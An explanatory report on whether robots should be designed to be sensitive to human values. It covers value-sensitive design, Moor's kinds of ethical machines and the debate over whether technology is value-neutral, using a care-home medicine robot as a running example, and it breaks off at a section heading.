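# Should Robots Be Designed to Be Sensitive to Human Values?

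## What does it mean to call a robot value-sensitive?

A value-sensitive robot takes account of human values such as safety, privacy and dignity, either because its makers considered those values when they designed it or because the robot itself can respond to them. The idea comes from two fields. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began, is a method for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. In machine ethics, philosophers and computer scientists try to build machines that take moral considerations into account in their own choices. Researchers call such a machine an artificial moral agent, though the term does not imply that the machine is responsible for what it does.

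People in machine ethics and people in value-sensitive design do not always mean the same thing by "value-sensitive". When Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) called for "value-sensitive AMAs" (artificial moral agents) in *Why Machine Ethics?*, they wanted machines that could assess the ethical acceptability of their own options. An engineer who practises value-sensitive design may be designing a hospital bed that makes no such assessments. We need to distinguish these meanings before we can say whether some or all robots should be value-sensitive.

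### Values, robots and autonomy

A value is something there is good reason to care about or protect. People often want things they have no good reason to want, and neglect things they have good reason to protect. A factory worker may want to take the guard off a cutting machine because it slows him down, but his safety is still a value even if he would give it up to finish early. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes aligning a system with values from aligning it with a person's instructions, intentions, interests, revealed preferences (what her choices suggest she wants) or ideal preferences (roughly, what she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly). A robot that does whatever its user tells it to do is following instructions, which may or may not serve a value.

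A robot, in the ordinary sense, is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts physically on them. Some writers use the word more broadly. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, counts software as well as hardware. Wendell Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, uses "(ro)bots", a word he coined with the philosopher Colin Allen for both physical robots and programs that roam computer networks. Peter Danielson objected to the broad usage when he reviewed Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A control system on a power grid may have to act before any human can step in. A program that collects personal data from the web does not have to act that fast, and Danielson saw no excuse for a company that runs one without human oversight. Grouping the two together makes the data-collecting program seem more urgent than it is.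 His objection seems right, and the ordinary sense of "robot" is safer.

An autonomous system is a machine that selects its actions from what it senses, without a person directing each step. Many robots are not autonomous in this sense. Danielson gives the example of the surgical robot, whose movements the surgeon controls in real time. Autonomy also comes in degrees, since a machine may choose its route across a room and nothing else. This engineering sense of autonomy is easy to confuse with personal autonomy, which is a value and means a person's standing to run her own life. A robot could be highly autonomous in the engineering sense and still violate the autonomy of the people it encounters.

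### A resident refuses her medicine

A robot in a care home might bring a resident her tablets every morning, and one morning she might say no and push the cup away.

Wallach, who works on bioethics at Yale, raised a case of this kind in a talk on AI and ethics, and said the problem is simple on one level but not necessarily simple to solve fully. The robot could wait and offer the tablets again, ask her what is wrong, fetch a nurse, or record the refusal and leave. Her health and autonomy are at stake, and so is her privacy if a visitor is sitting by the bed. What the robot should do also depends largely on why she refused. The tablets may make her sick, she may be confused about what day it is, or she may have noticed that the cup holds somebody else's tablets. She may also have thought about it and decided she no longer wants to take them.

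In their survey of work on artificial moral agents, Reiter, Norman and colleagues list machines whose decisions have moral implications, including robots that uphold the autonomy and dignity of older people, autonomous vehicles, and robots that guide children through lessons.

### Three senses of the word

The robot in the care home could be value-sensitive in three quite different ways.

A value-sensitive robot could be value-designed, meaning that its makers followed a process that considered human values. A clear case would be a robot made using value-sensitive design, which Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) describe as an established method for integrating values into technical design. Before building anything, the team would identify everyone the robot affects, including the resident and nurses who use it and people who do not, such as a visiting relative or the woman in the next bed.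 The team would ask these stakeholders what should happen when somebody refuses. In this sense, the makers are the ones who are sensitive to values, and even a conscientious team can produce a robot that responds to a refusal by beeping at the resident until she gives in.

The robot could be value-embodying, meaning that its makers designed it to serve a value and it does serve that value when people use it properly. Suppose they designed it for the resident's health and her freedom to refuse. If she refuses her tablets, it offers them once more after twenty minutes, and if she refuses again, it notifies the nurse. It never blocks her way or raises its volume. If this routine protects her health and leaves the choice with her, the robot embodies both values. It would run the same routine whether she was nauseous, confused or certain of her decision.

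A robot could instead be value-responsive, meaning that it detects which values are at stake in a situation and changes its action accordingly. When the resident says that the tablets look wrong, it takes the cup away and calls the nurse at once, because her safety is now in question. When her daughter is in the room, it does not say the name of the drug aloud. When the resident explains calmly that she has decided to stop, it reports this to the nurse and does not come back every twenty minutes to try again. The robot also has to respond to whose decision this is. Moor argues that even if a robot were perfectly competent to decide what someone should have for her next meal, she would still be justified in preferring to decide for herself.

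It would be convenient if these three properties always came together. They do not.

A welding arm in a car plant may stand behind a steel fence, with a switch that cuts the power when somebody opens the gate. The guarded arm embodies safety, because engineers added the fence and the switch to prevent injuries, and people who use the equipment properly do not get hurt. Yet it detects nothing about values. The switch registers only an open gate, and it would cut the power even if the wind had blown the gate open. In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece, Danielson gives separation from people as one alternative to machine autonomy, already in use for factory and mining robots. He adds the example of lifts, which are in effect driverless trains on vertical tracks. Lifts need no program for choosing whom to run over, because the shaft keeps everyone off the track.

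Conversely, a careless design process can produce a value-responsive robot. Suppose a firm wants a care-home robot that finishes its rounds quickly, and trains it on recordings of experienced carers because the recordings are cheap. These carers back off when a resident is frightened and lower their voices when a visitor is present, and the robot learns both habits. Nobody at the firm has considered dignity or privacy, yet the robot detects signs that one or the other is at stake and adjusts its behaviour, at least in situations like those on the recordings. This makes it value-responsive, but it does not embody dignity, because nobody designed it for dignity. The firm cannot say why the robot behaves well or when it will stop doing so, which justifies this verdict even if it seems harsh.

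A robot can also be value-designed and still fail to embody the value. A team might consult residents for a year about their fear of falling and then build an alarm that misses most falls. The two senses still overlap, because nobody can design a machine for safety without considering safety at some point. But advocates of value-sensitive design have in mind much more than one engineer thinking about one value for an afternoon.

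### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Philosophers had drawn similar distinctions before. The most influential scheme, Moor's, sorts agents into four levels, from weakest to strongest, by the role ethics plays in what they do.

- An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders.
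- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. The warning device that alerts a pilot when the plane is near the ground is one.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. For an example Moor had to go to fiction, to Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act, beginning with a ban on harming humans. Writing in 2009, he called real robots of this kind futuristic.
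- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgements too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard case.

The important distinction in this scheme is between implicit and explicit agents. Moor says an explicit agent acts *from* ethics, while an implicit agent acts only *according to* ethics. The cockpit device does what someone concerned for the passengers would want, but it works by comparing an altitude with a threshold, without any such concern.

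Moor's categories only partly match the three senses. An implicit ethical agent is close to a value-embodying robot, and an explicit ethical agent is a sophisticated value-responsive robot. Value-designed robots have no category of their own, because Moor classifies machines and "value-designed" describes what their makers did. An ethical impact agent need not be value-sensitive in any of the three senses. None of the senses requires consciousness or free will, so a robot can be value-sensitive without being a full ethical agent.

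The boundaries are less firm than the list suggests. In his talk, Wallach used the robot camel jockeys to illustrate implicit agents, whereas Moor files them under ethical impact. Wallach's example looks like a slip, but if the builders set out to spare children, the robots have at least some claim to be implicit agents on Moor's own definition. Classifying the machine therefore requires knowing something about its builders. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), an earlier version of the scheme, already allows that one agent can be of several kinds, and that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. The care robot is plainly implicit if it has one fixed routine for refusals, but if it has a dozen, with sensors to pick among them, it is hard to say at which routine it became explicit.

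Moor also noticed that a machine can have vice built in, just as the cockpit device has virtue built in. A home computer that a virus has turned into a source of spam is, in his terms, an implicit *unethical* agent. The fact that a machine has a value designed into it is therefore little reason to approve of the machine until we know that the value is worth protecting. This is one more reason to define values by good reasons rather than mere wants.

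The scheme remains in use: Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses how much it can still offer regulators in the light of the European Union's AI Act.

### Two axes: autonomy and sensitivity

Wallach and Allen proposed a continuum in place of Moor's levels. A Yale Scientific profile of Wallach describes its two dimensions as autonomy, which is what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity, which concerns the inputs it can use to make decisions. The profile places a hammer and a thermostat on the continuum, and we can use the same two dimensions to place a robot vacuum and the care robot.

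| Machine | Autonomy | Sensitivity to values |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer | None. A person directs every blow. | None. |
| Thermostat | Very little. It turns a furnace or a fan on and off. | Practically none. It registers temperature, and cannot tell an empty room from one with a sick child in it. |
| Robot vacuum | Some. It picks its own way around a room with little supervision. | Practically none in an ordinary model, which treats a ladybird like a crumb. |
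| Care robot | A good deal. It moves among people, approaches them and offers them things. | Depends on the build, from none (a trolley with a timetable) to the value-responsive robot described above. |

Every machine with a sensor, even a thermostat, is sensitive to something. Sensitivity is of interest here only to the extent that the machine's inputs bear on values.

Autonomy and sensitivity can also vary separately. The driverless trains running in several cities in 2006 had autonomy but next to no sensitivity, and Allen and colleagues called them "ethically oblivious". A program that points out ethical considerations to a doctor but leaves the decision to her would be the reverse case. Wallach and Allen worry about machines becoming highly autonomous while remaining almost insensitive to values.

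They distinguish two kinds of machine morality, operational and functional. A machine has operational morality when the moral significance of its actions lies entirely with the humans who design and use it. The designers foresee the situations the machine will meet and program a suitable response to each. A machine has functional morality when it can make moral judgements itself in choosing a course of action, without direct instructions from a human. Some later writers have adopted the term for more limited machines. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, calls limited artificial moral agents "functionally moral systems".

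According to *The Conscience Of The Machine*, an article in Philosophy Now, a machine needs functional morality once its designers can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs. Allen and colleagues thought engineers were already in this position in 2006. Hundreds of people may contribute to one machine, with components from different companies, and no person or group may fully understand how the finished system will respond to a complex flow of new inputs.

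On this account, the boundary between the two kinds of morality depends as much on what the designers can foresee as on what is inside the machine. The same care robot might need only operational morality in a small home with six residents and a fixed routine, but something more in a large hospital.

Yale Scientific uses a patient who refuses medication as an example of a foreseeable situation, where designers can program the desired behaviour directly. Any competent designer will foresee that some resident will refuse, but it is much harder to foresee every reason she might have, and the reasons determine which values are at stake. A designer who foresees only the refusal can write the twenty-minute routine. To handle the wrong tablets, the visiting daughter and the settled decision, the designer must either have thought of each one in advance or have given the robot some way of telling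 them apart. A robot with a long enough list of foreseen cases could be value-responsive while its morality remained operational, so "value-responsive" and "functionally moral" do not mean the same thing.

### The restriction

The claim at issue, which this report calls the restriction, is that people should develop only value-sensitive robots. Earlier versions of it exist. Allen and colleagues wrote that designing value-sensitive artificial moral agents would not be easy, "but it's necessary and inevitable". Wallach later argued that either engineers build moral decision-making into autonomous machines, including weapons and service robots, or society must stop such machines from spreading into ever more activities. Both statements are narrower than the restriction because they concern autonomous machines, so a surgeon's remote-controlled instrument would not fall under either.

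What the restriction rules out depends on the sense of "value-sensitive" that one puts into it.

If "value-sensitive" means value-designed, the restriction governs how companies work. An inspector would check whom the makers consulted and what they did with the answers. The welding arm could pass if its makers had gone through this process, and so could the medicine robot that beeps until the resident gives in. The robot trained on cheap recordings would fail, even if it behaved gently.

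If "value-sensitive" means value-embodying, the restriction applies to the product, and the inspector has to check whether the machine serves the value its makers designed it for. The welding arm passes, but the alarm that misses falls does not. The welding arm embodies safety and perhaps nothing else, which may be enough behind a fence. But a medicine robot that kept the resident safe and ignored her refusals would also embody a value, so the restriction has to specify which values a robot must embody.

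If "value-sensitive" means value-responsive, the restriction applies to what the robot itself can do and becomes far more demanding. The inspector would have to test the medicine robot with residents who refuse for different reasons and see whether it treats them differently. The welding arm fails even with its fence, and so does every ordinary robot vacuum. The surgical robot also fails, unless the surgeon's own sensitivity to the patient counts as part of the machine.

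## Do robots carry values even if nobody designs for them?

The value-neutrality thesis holds that tools are not good or bad in themselves, and that only what people do with them is. Someone can use a knife to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one, and on this view only the act is bad or good. The slogan "guns don't kill, people kill" applies the same idea to firearms. If robots were neutral in this way, it would make more sense to regulate their use than to restrict which ones people may build.

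The thesis is popular with the public and technology developers, but philosophers rarely defend it in print. Heyndels had trouble finding explicit defences and named one clear exception, Joseph Pitt, who used the slogan as the title of a 2014 article. Philosophers still dispute his argument. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, assess his debate with David Morrow about whether technology is value-laden and who is responsible for what it does.

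### Where is the value in a bridge?

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument as follows. If artefacts contain values in any interesting sense, people must be able to identify those values by examining the artefacts. But people cannot do this, so artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt tests the idea on Langdon Winner's famous claim that the New York city planner Robert Moses built the bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses, so that Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport could not reach the beaches. (Other scholars dispute the history, and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument.) Pitt imagines holding the engineer's drawing of one of these bridges, which gives the clearance and the depth of the roadbed. He asks why anyone should call the first number a racist value and the second a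 measurement. He sees bricks and pavement, and asks what colour or weight the values have.

Pitt does grant that engineers make value judgements. For example, somebody has to weigh cost against lives when deciding how much evidence of safety is enough before a builder may switch to a cheaper way of casting concrete ceilings. But people weigh such things in every decision they make, so he thinks it is trivial to say that they also do it when they build things.

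Miller rejects both premises. A value can be present even if hardly anyone notices it. Some cities put high bars between the seats of their benches, which stop homeless people from sleeping there. Most passers-by never think about the bars, but anyone who wonders why they are there can work it out. On Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if some value-laden function requires certain physical features and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. This answers Pitt's point about his two numbers, because the roadbed needs its depth to carry traffic, whereas on Winner's version of the story only the wish to keep buses out explains the clearance.

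Miller thinks the point is not trivial, because built things last. Attitudes to race in America changed a great deal after Moses, but his bridges remained. Making the New York subway accessible to disabled people would now mean digging much of it up, though the original builders could have planned for access.

I find no fault in Miller's case against Pitt where somebody had a purpose.

Miller's test helps less when nobody intended the harm. In a widely watched video from 2009, an HP camera follows a white woman's face as she moves but not a Black man's. Miller thinks such failures may reveal the makers' tacit judgements about whose needs matter. But haste or saving money on test photographs would explain the fault just as well, so his test does not settle which values the camera embodies.

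Suppose a care robot uses a camera like this to find residents. It brings white residents their medication on time but rolls past Black residents twice, so they get theirs late. Nobody at the firm intended this, and the nurses follow the manual exactly when they use the robot.

The slogan about guns doesn't help much here, because no user has done anything wrong. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies makes a related point about autonomous weapons, which can kill people by themselves. Pitt could still blame whoever chose the camera, and may well be right, but that moves the blame from the robot's users to its designers.

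### The dike, the knife, the pacemaker and the recommender

The best-known alternative to neutrality comes from the philosophers Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?* As before, for an artefact to embody a value, its makers must have designed it for that value, and it must serve the value in proper use. Kroes and van de Poel add that it must do so *because* its makers designed it to, not by luck.

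A sea dike passes. Engineers design dikes to protect people from floods, and dikes do protect them, so a dike embodies safety.

A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because its makers designed it to cut bread. Likewise, cutting bread may contribute to somebody's health, but the knife does not embody health, because ordinary knife-makers do not design for it.

A badly designed pacemaker fails for the opposite reason. Its makers had the patient's well-being in mind and the device does nothing for it.

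The hard case is a recommender system, a program that picks what people see next. Its designers want to serve their customers, but it systematically steers people into filter bubbles, where they see only views like their own. Nobody designed it for untruth or disrespect, so on this account it embodies neither. Van de Poel admits that this might seem wrong, but he keeps the condition about intention because without it the bread knife would embody killing, and nearly every object would embody every misuse somebody could think of.

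He argues that once the recommender keeps causing a harm, its designers can no longer excuse themselves by saying they did not intend it. They are then obliged to redesign the system for the opposite value. Until they do, the system fails to embody a good value, but it does not thereby embody a bad one.

By the same reasoning, the care robot with the faulty camera does not embody racism but fails to embody equal treatment, and the firm must fix it once the pattern is clear. This puts the duty on the right people, but it is a rather weak description of the robot. A table lamp also fails to embody equal treatment, since nobody designed it for that, yet only the robot leaves people waiting for medicine. Because the description misses this difference, all the criticism has to rest on the firm's obligation to redesign the robot.

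### Why one crash does not show that a car is unsafe

This account distinguishes three kinds of values that people often confuse. Intended values are those designers aim for. Realised values are those that result when the system operates. Embodied values are those that designers intended and that proper use would realise.

If a self-driving car crashes and several people die, the car did not realise safety in that accident. It may still embody safety, because the circumstances may have been exceptional or somebody may have used the car in a way its makers ruled out. To find out whether it does, an investigator would need to know how the car performs when people use it properly in normal conditions.

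Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the problem of the wrong kind of reasons. If you promise somebody a vase, you have a reason to protect it from thieves, but that reason comes from your promise, not from anything about the vase. Similarly, a designer's good intentions are facts about the designer rather than the robot, and a single accident may be due mostly to the circumstances that day.

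A manufacturer could misuse the distinction by calling every crash exceptional. It excuses one crash or a few odd ones, but not repeated crashes at ordinary junctions in ordinary rain, because people bought the car to drive in those conditions.

The distinction also helps with repairs. If nurses load the care robot's trays in the wrong order, the home should change how they use it. If they load the trays correctly and the robot still delivers the wrong tablets, the firm should change the design. And if the robot harms people in a way nobody had considered, as with the camera, the firm has to add a value to those it designs for. It may have to do this more than once, since a robot that learns can lose a value its designers gave it.

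### What the robot lets people do

Michael Klenk, another philosopher of technology, thinks we shouldn't use designers' intentions to identify an object's values, because nobody can see those intentions in the finished object. A designer might choose wood because it is cheap, local, pleasant to touch or free of some health hazard, and the wood looks the same in every case. Design documents help only to a limited extent. If a second firm copies a prototype exactly but for different reasons, an account based on intentions may imply that two indistinguishable machines have different values.

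Klenk also objects that the account fixes an artefact's value at its creation, although people later find new uses for things, such as listening to sermons on portable cassette players. Van de Poel has a fair reply, because he counts the plan for using an artefact as part of the artefact. Users who work out a new use and teach it to others have therefore redesigned it, even if they don't physically change it. The worry about seeing intentions is harder to answer. It would trouble any inspector who had to decide whether a robot embodied the right values with only the robot and its maker's word as evidence.

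Klenk explains an artefact's values by its affordances instead of its designer's intentions. An affordance is what an object allows a particular user to do. A chair affords sitting to most adults, but lifting only to those strong enough. On his account, an artefact embodies a value if it gives some group of people, in certain conditions, an ability there is reason to welcome or oppose. An AK-47 makes killing easy, which there is reason to oppose, so the rifle is bad whatever its designer intended.

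This raises the bread knife problem again. Klenk mentions a comic film in which a murderer takes years to kill his victim with a spoon, so killing is one of a spoon's affordances. To avoid judging spoons bad for that reason, he asks how many people would gain the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. He concedes that nobody has defined "normal" without relying on value judgements, but hopes that a tacit understanding will be enough in practice.

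Klenk's account allows the harsher verdict on the care robot. The robot gives white residents the ability to get their medicine on time and largely withholds it from Black residents. There is reason to oppose that arrangement even though the firm is innocent. But the definition suits rifles better than robots, because a rifle does its harm through somebody who uses it, while a robot may knock down a visitor who was not trying to use it. To cover that case, Klenk would have to describe the collision in terms of an ability the robot gave somebody else, perhaps the nurse's ability to leave the corridor unattended.

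### Values that people attribute

Both accounts place values at least partly in the artefact. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, think this is a mistake. They treat a value as whatever a person or group regards as important, and they argue that people attribute values to machines because of what the machines do among people. On this view, technology and society produce each other, which philosophers call co-production, and the meaning of a value can change in the process.

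Their best example is a study of online advertising rather than robots. Lambrecht and Tucker found that fewer women than men saw an explicitly gender-neutral advertisement for science and engineering jobs on a social network. The network auctions the chance to show each viewer an ad, and companies selling products bid high to reach young women, so showing them any ad cost more. A programmer reading the code would find no preference for men. The bias came from the code together with the advertisers' budgets and ideas about who buys what.

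Johnson and Verdicchio also challenge van de Poel with the case of the Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. Suppose its designers intended it to defend Israeli lives, and it does until Hamas finds a tactic that gets missiles through. They ask whether the system has then lost the value it embodied and, if so, who removed it, since nobody changed the code.

Van de Poel could reply that only the realised value has changed, because the system still protects people under the conditions its designers planned for. That reply works for the first surprise attack. But if the new tactic becomes routine, the appropriate circumstances have changed, and the system may stop embodying the value even though the machine is the same. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that embodiment depends on what surrounds a machine, but less fair in suggesting that van de Poel looks for values mainly in code, since he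 counts people and institutions as parts of an AI system.

The deeper disagreement is about what a value is. If a value is something there is good reason to protect, then people can be wrong about which values a machine serves. Attribution explains how a complaint starts, but it does not make the complaint true. The Black residents in the care home wait longer for their medicine whether or not anybody ever calls the robot unfair.

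Johnson and Verdicchio's most useful argument is that redesign has to involve much more than recoding. In the care home, somebody should replace the camera, but also ask why the buyer accepted it without a trial and why late medicine for some residents did not show up in anyone's records.

### What roboticists talk about

If intentions matter as much as Kroes and van de Poel think, it helps to know which values roboticists have in mind. In *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots*, Cheon and Su looked for these values in an oral-history archive from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which had collected interviews with more than 90 pioneers of robotics about their lives and careers. They picked the 27 people who had worked on at least one humanoid robot. Cheon and Su coded the transcripts separately, then compared their codes and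 agreed on themes.

The roboticists interviewed said remarkably little about values or ethics. They mentioned safety most, usually meaning the physical safety of a person near the robot. They also mentioned reliability, transparency and human dignity. Many were more interested in using humanoids to study people, by building models of how humans walk, move their fingers or think.

Their careers may partly explain this. Seventeen of the 27 had not set out to work in robotics. Ten came to it by chance, and seven moved into it as their research broadened. Most had trained in engineering, and Cheon and Su suggest that these roboticists brought that field's concern for physical safety with them.

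The interviewees' silence about other values is weak evidence that they don't hold them. The interviewers were recording the history of a field, and people telling the story of their careers may not mention a view about dignity that they hold firmly. Cheon and Su acknowledge this. The interviewees were also pioneers, so they may not represent the people who design robots today.

The study offers even weaker evidence on whether roboticists' values reach their robots. Cheon and Su wanted to know how designers' values shape the features and functions of their machines, and they cite earlier writers who hold that the two are inseparable, but they examined no robots. To show an influence, a researcher would have to compare machines from teams with different values, or follow a particular decision from a meeting to a finished part. The interviews do suggest a gap in the values engineers design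 for. If engineers think mostly about collisions, then by Kroes and van de Poel's account their robots will embody physical safety at best, and any protection of someone's dignity will be accidental.

### What this gives the restriction

The restriction depends on a general premise from this debate, that people who build robots affect values whether or not they think about those values. The faulty camera delays some residents' medicine whichever account is right. Even Pitt can accept the premise, since he agrees that value judgements go into everything people make.

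If robots carry values even when nobody designs for them, makers have a reason to find out which values their robots will affect. In *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, Costa and Andrade (2024) criticise Pitt and defend value-sensitive design. To justify requiring value-sensitive design by law, one would also have to show that it leads to better robots.

The premise gives much less support to requiring every robot to be value-responsive. A sea dike affects thousands of lives without sensing anything. The care robot needs a camera that finds every resident's face equally well, and the firm can test for that before it sells any robots. Once the camera works, the robot can treat residents equally on its medicine round without being able to detect that fairness is at stake.

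## How does value-sensitive design work, and whose values does it count?

A firm could use value-sensitive design to look for the fault in its care robot's camera before selling any robots. The method goes back to a 1992 paper in which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn analysed human agency and responsible computer system design, and called for research into people's moral psychology. Friedman first used the name in the mid-1990s. In 1999 she and Kahn joined Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up a laboratory to develop the method. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) is a book-length account of it.

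*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 techniques, with examples mostly from software, phones and medical implants. It defines a value as whatever is important to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics. This definition is looser than "something there is good reason to care about or protect", and much of the criticism of the method concerns that difference.

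### Three investigations

The work consists of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

In a conceptual investigation, before consulting anyone, the team lists the people the robot would affect and how it might help or harm each of them, then names the value behind each benefit or harm. This is sometimes easy, as when filming a resident in the bath bears on privacy. Companionship is harder, because Friedman and colleagues think it may bear on accountability, identity and moral personhood as well as psychological welfare. The team also writes a working definition of each value, and treats all of these results as provisional.

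In an empirical investigation, the team asks the people on its list for their views. An interviewer might ask whether it is all right or not all right for the robot to have a certain feature, and then ask why. Rough models help too. Researchers studying the security of implanted heart devices showed patients several ways to protect them, including a bracelet with the device's password on it and a tattoo that encoded the password as a barcode. A patient with no opinion about security in general can still say whether she would wear the tattoo. The team then sorts people's judgements and reasons into categories. The sorting manual for one study of web cameras in a public plaza ran to 36 pages.

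A technical investigation looks at the technology itself, either by analysing an existing product or by designing a new one. Friedman and her collaborators did both with cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. They used a model of informed consent to find faults in late-1990s web browsers, then built an add-on for the Mozilla browser that let people manage cookies as they arrived. For the care robot, engineers would measure how often the camera misses each resident's face.

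In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning call the method iterative, meaning the team revisits the investigations as it learns more. Suppose the engineers discover that the camera misses Black residents. The team adds equal treatment to its list of values and considers giving everyone a wristband that the robot can detect. When it asks the residents, several say the wristband would make them feel like parcels. The team then adds dignity to the list, and the engineers go back to the camera.

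This could go on indefinitely because the method has no rule for when to stop, only the motto "progress, not perfection". In practice, the budget may determine when it ends.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Direct stakeholders interact with the technology, and indirect stakeholders feel its effects without using it. People easily overlook the indirect ones. Researchers analysing the stakeholders of a phone app for bus passengers found that the drivers were important too, although the app was not for them. In the care home, indirect stakeholders include the cleaner who keeps passing in front of the camera and a carer who loses shifts because of the robot. A nurse whose father lives there belongs to both groups.

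A robot affects almost everyone a little, so the design team has to limit which groups it considers. Friedman and colleagues advise listing as many indirectly affected groups as possible, then giving priority to those the robot affects strongly, particularly where there is a moral issue, and to large groups it affects somewhat. They also expect the team to explain why it includes some groups and leaves others out.

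People on the list may still not be heard. A nursing assistant with concerns about the robot will probably still praise it in front of a manager. Friedman and colleagues recognise this problem with junior employees and say designers should make it as safe as possible for them to raise concerns. For people who cannot easily take part, such as residents with advanced dementia, the researchers want representatives from the same group or, failing that, advocates.

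### Value tensions, dams and flows

A value tension arises when serving one value makes it harder to serve another, or when people want different things from the same design. It can arise within one person, such as a resident who wants the robot to notice if she falls but also wants it to stop watching her.

*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) distinguishes conflicts between values from conflicts between people. A lighter car uses less energy but is harder to fit with airbags and anti-lock brakes, so sustainability and safety conflict even if everyone agrees that both matter. People may also disagree about whether a value is relevant to a design, how important it is, what it means, or what it requires in a given case.

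"Value dams and flows" is a technique for handling conflicts between people. The design team first removes every "dam", an option to which even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object. It then favours the "flows", the remaining options that a good percentage of people find appealing. Researchers used the technique to rule out protections that patients with heart implants found objectionable. They also used it to identify when phone apps that let parents monitor teenagers should not collect certain data.

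This protects minorities better than a majority vote would, but the result depends heavily on whom the team counts. Friedman and colleagues report a working threshold of about 7 to 10 per cent for a dam, and call the right figure an open research question. Suppose the care home surveys 30 residents, 12 staff and 18 relatives about leaving the robot's camera on in bedrooms at night, and six residents strongly object. They make up 10 per cent of the 60 people surveyed, so the option is a dam. If the firm surveys 40 more relatives and none objects, the same six residents make up only 6 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the camera stays on.

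Counting each group separately would prevent this, because the six are 20 per cent of the residents, who sleep in those bedrooms. It would not help a resident who was alone in being terrified of the camera, since she would be about 3 per cent of that group.

Designers can also negotiate, though van de Poel warns that a compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect everyone else. Or people may agree on a requirement for different reasons. A daughter might want the camera off at night to protect her mother's dignity, while the manager wants it off because he fears a data leak.

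### From privacy to a camera shutter

An engineer cannot test a robot for "privacy", even when everyone agrees that privacy matters. Van de Poel's value hierarchy translates a value into norms, which state what the value demands in a particular setting, and then translates each norm into requirements that engineers can test. Anyone can also read the hierarchy from the bottom up, by asking what a requirement is for.

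Delft Design for Values (2018) recounts one of his own examples, the design of housing for chickens. The value is animal welfare, and a designer has to decide what that means before she can decide on the size of a cage. If welfare means meeting the needs that chickens have in natural conditions, she may choose a different cage than if it means keeping their stress low.

A hierarchy for the care robot might look like this.

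| Level | For the care robot | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Whether privacy matters here, and what it means |
| Norm | Nobody may see a resident through the robot while she washes, dresses or uses the toilet. | Which situations are private, and whether this covers enough of them |
| Requirement | A shutter covers the lens before the robot enters a bathroom, and stays shut until the robot has left. | Whether the room is a good guide to the situation |
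| Test | The robot enters bathrooms 500 times, and the camera never captures an image inside. | How many failures are tolerable, and which conditions to test |

At the top, van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy. If privacy is secrecy, the robot should collect as little personal data as it can and delete what it no longer needs. If privacy is control, residents must be able to decide who receives which data, and to change their minds later. If privacy is what philosophers call contextual integrity, information should flow only where people find it appropriate in that setting. For example, a nurse may learn about a resident's rash, but a visitor in the corridor may not. The norm in the table fits secrecy best. A team that started from control might let each resident decide about the camera.

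The requirement is easy to check, but it does not fully satisfy the norm, because many residents dress in their bedrooms. The team would need a second requirement for bedrooms, perhaps that the shutter stays closed until the resident invites the robot in. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a practical guide from a European farming-technology project, notes more generally that the layers cannot be deduced from one another. Someone has to translate each layer into the next, and may make mistakes.

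Even the test involves a judgement. If the shutter works 500 times out of 500, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, since the usual 95 per cent upper limit after *n* tests without a failure is roughly 3/*n*. At that rate, a robot that enters bathrooms 40 times a day could film inside one about every four days. To rule out more than one failure a year with the same confidence, the firm would need nearly 44,000 tests without a failure. Somebody has to decide whether that many tests are worth the money, or whether to redesign the shutter so that it fails shut.

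There is also a safety problem. If a resident falls in the bathroom, the robot may not see her. Van de Poel describes four ways to handle a conflict of this kind:

- **Optimising.** The team puts privacy and safety on a common scale and picks the design with the best total. It then has to say how many minutes of filming are as bad as an hour on the floor.
- **Satisficing.** The team sets a minimum for each value, such as no images from the bathroom and an alert to staff within ten minutes of a fall, and accepts a design that meets both.
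- **Respecification.** The team looks for another adequate reading of one of the values. If privacy means control, the resident could open the shutter herself by calling for help.
- **Innovation.** The team looks for a new design that avoids the conflict, such as a sensor that registers a body on the floor without making a picture.

The sensor seems the best of these if it works, but some residents may dislike having any machine in the bathroom. Van de Poel mentions Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, which people found intrusive even when it was not recording. A closed shutter may not reassure a resident who cannot see that it is closed.

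Designers who use the hierarchy still have to make judgements, but people outside the team can see each one and object to it. For example, a relative who reads "bathroom" in the requirement can point out that her mother dresses in the bedroom.

### Cards, a compass and a standard

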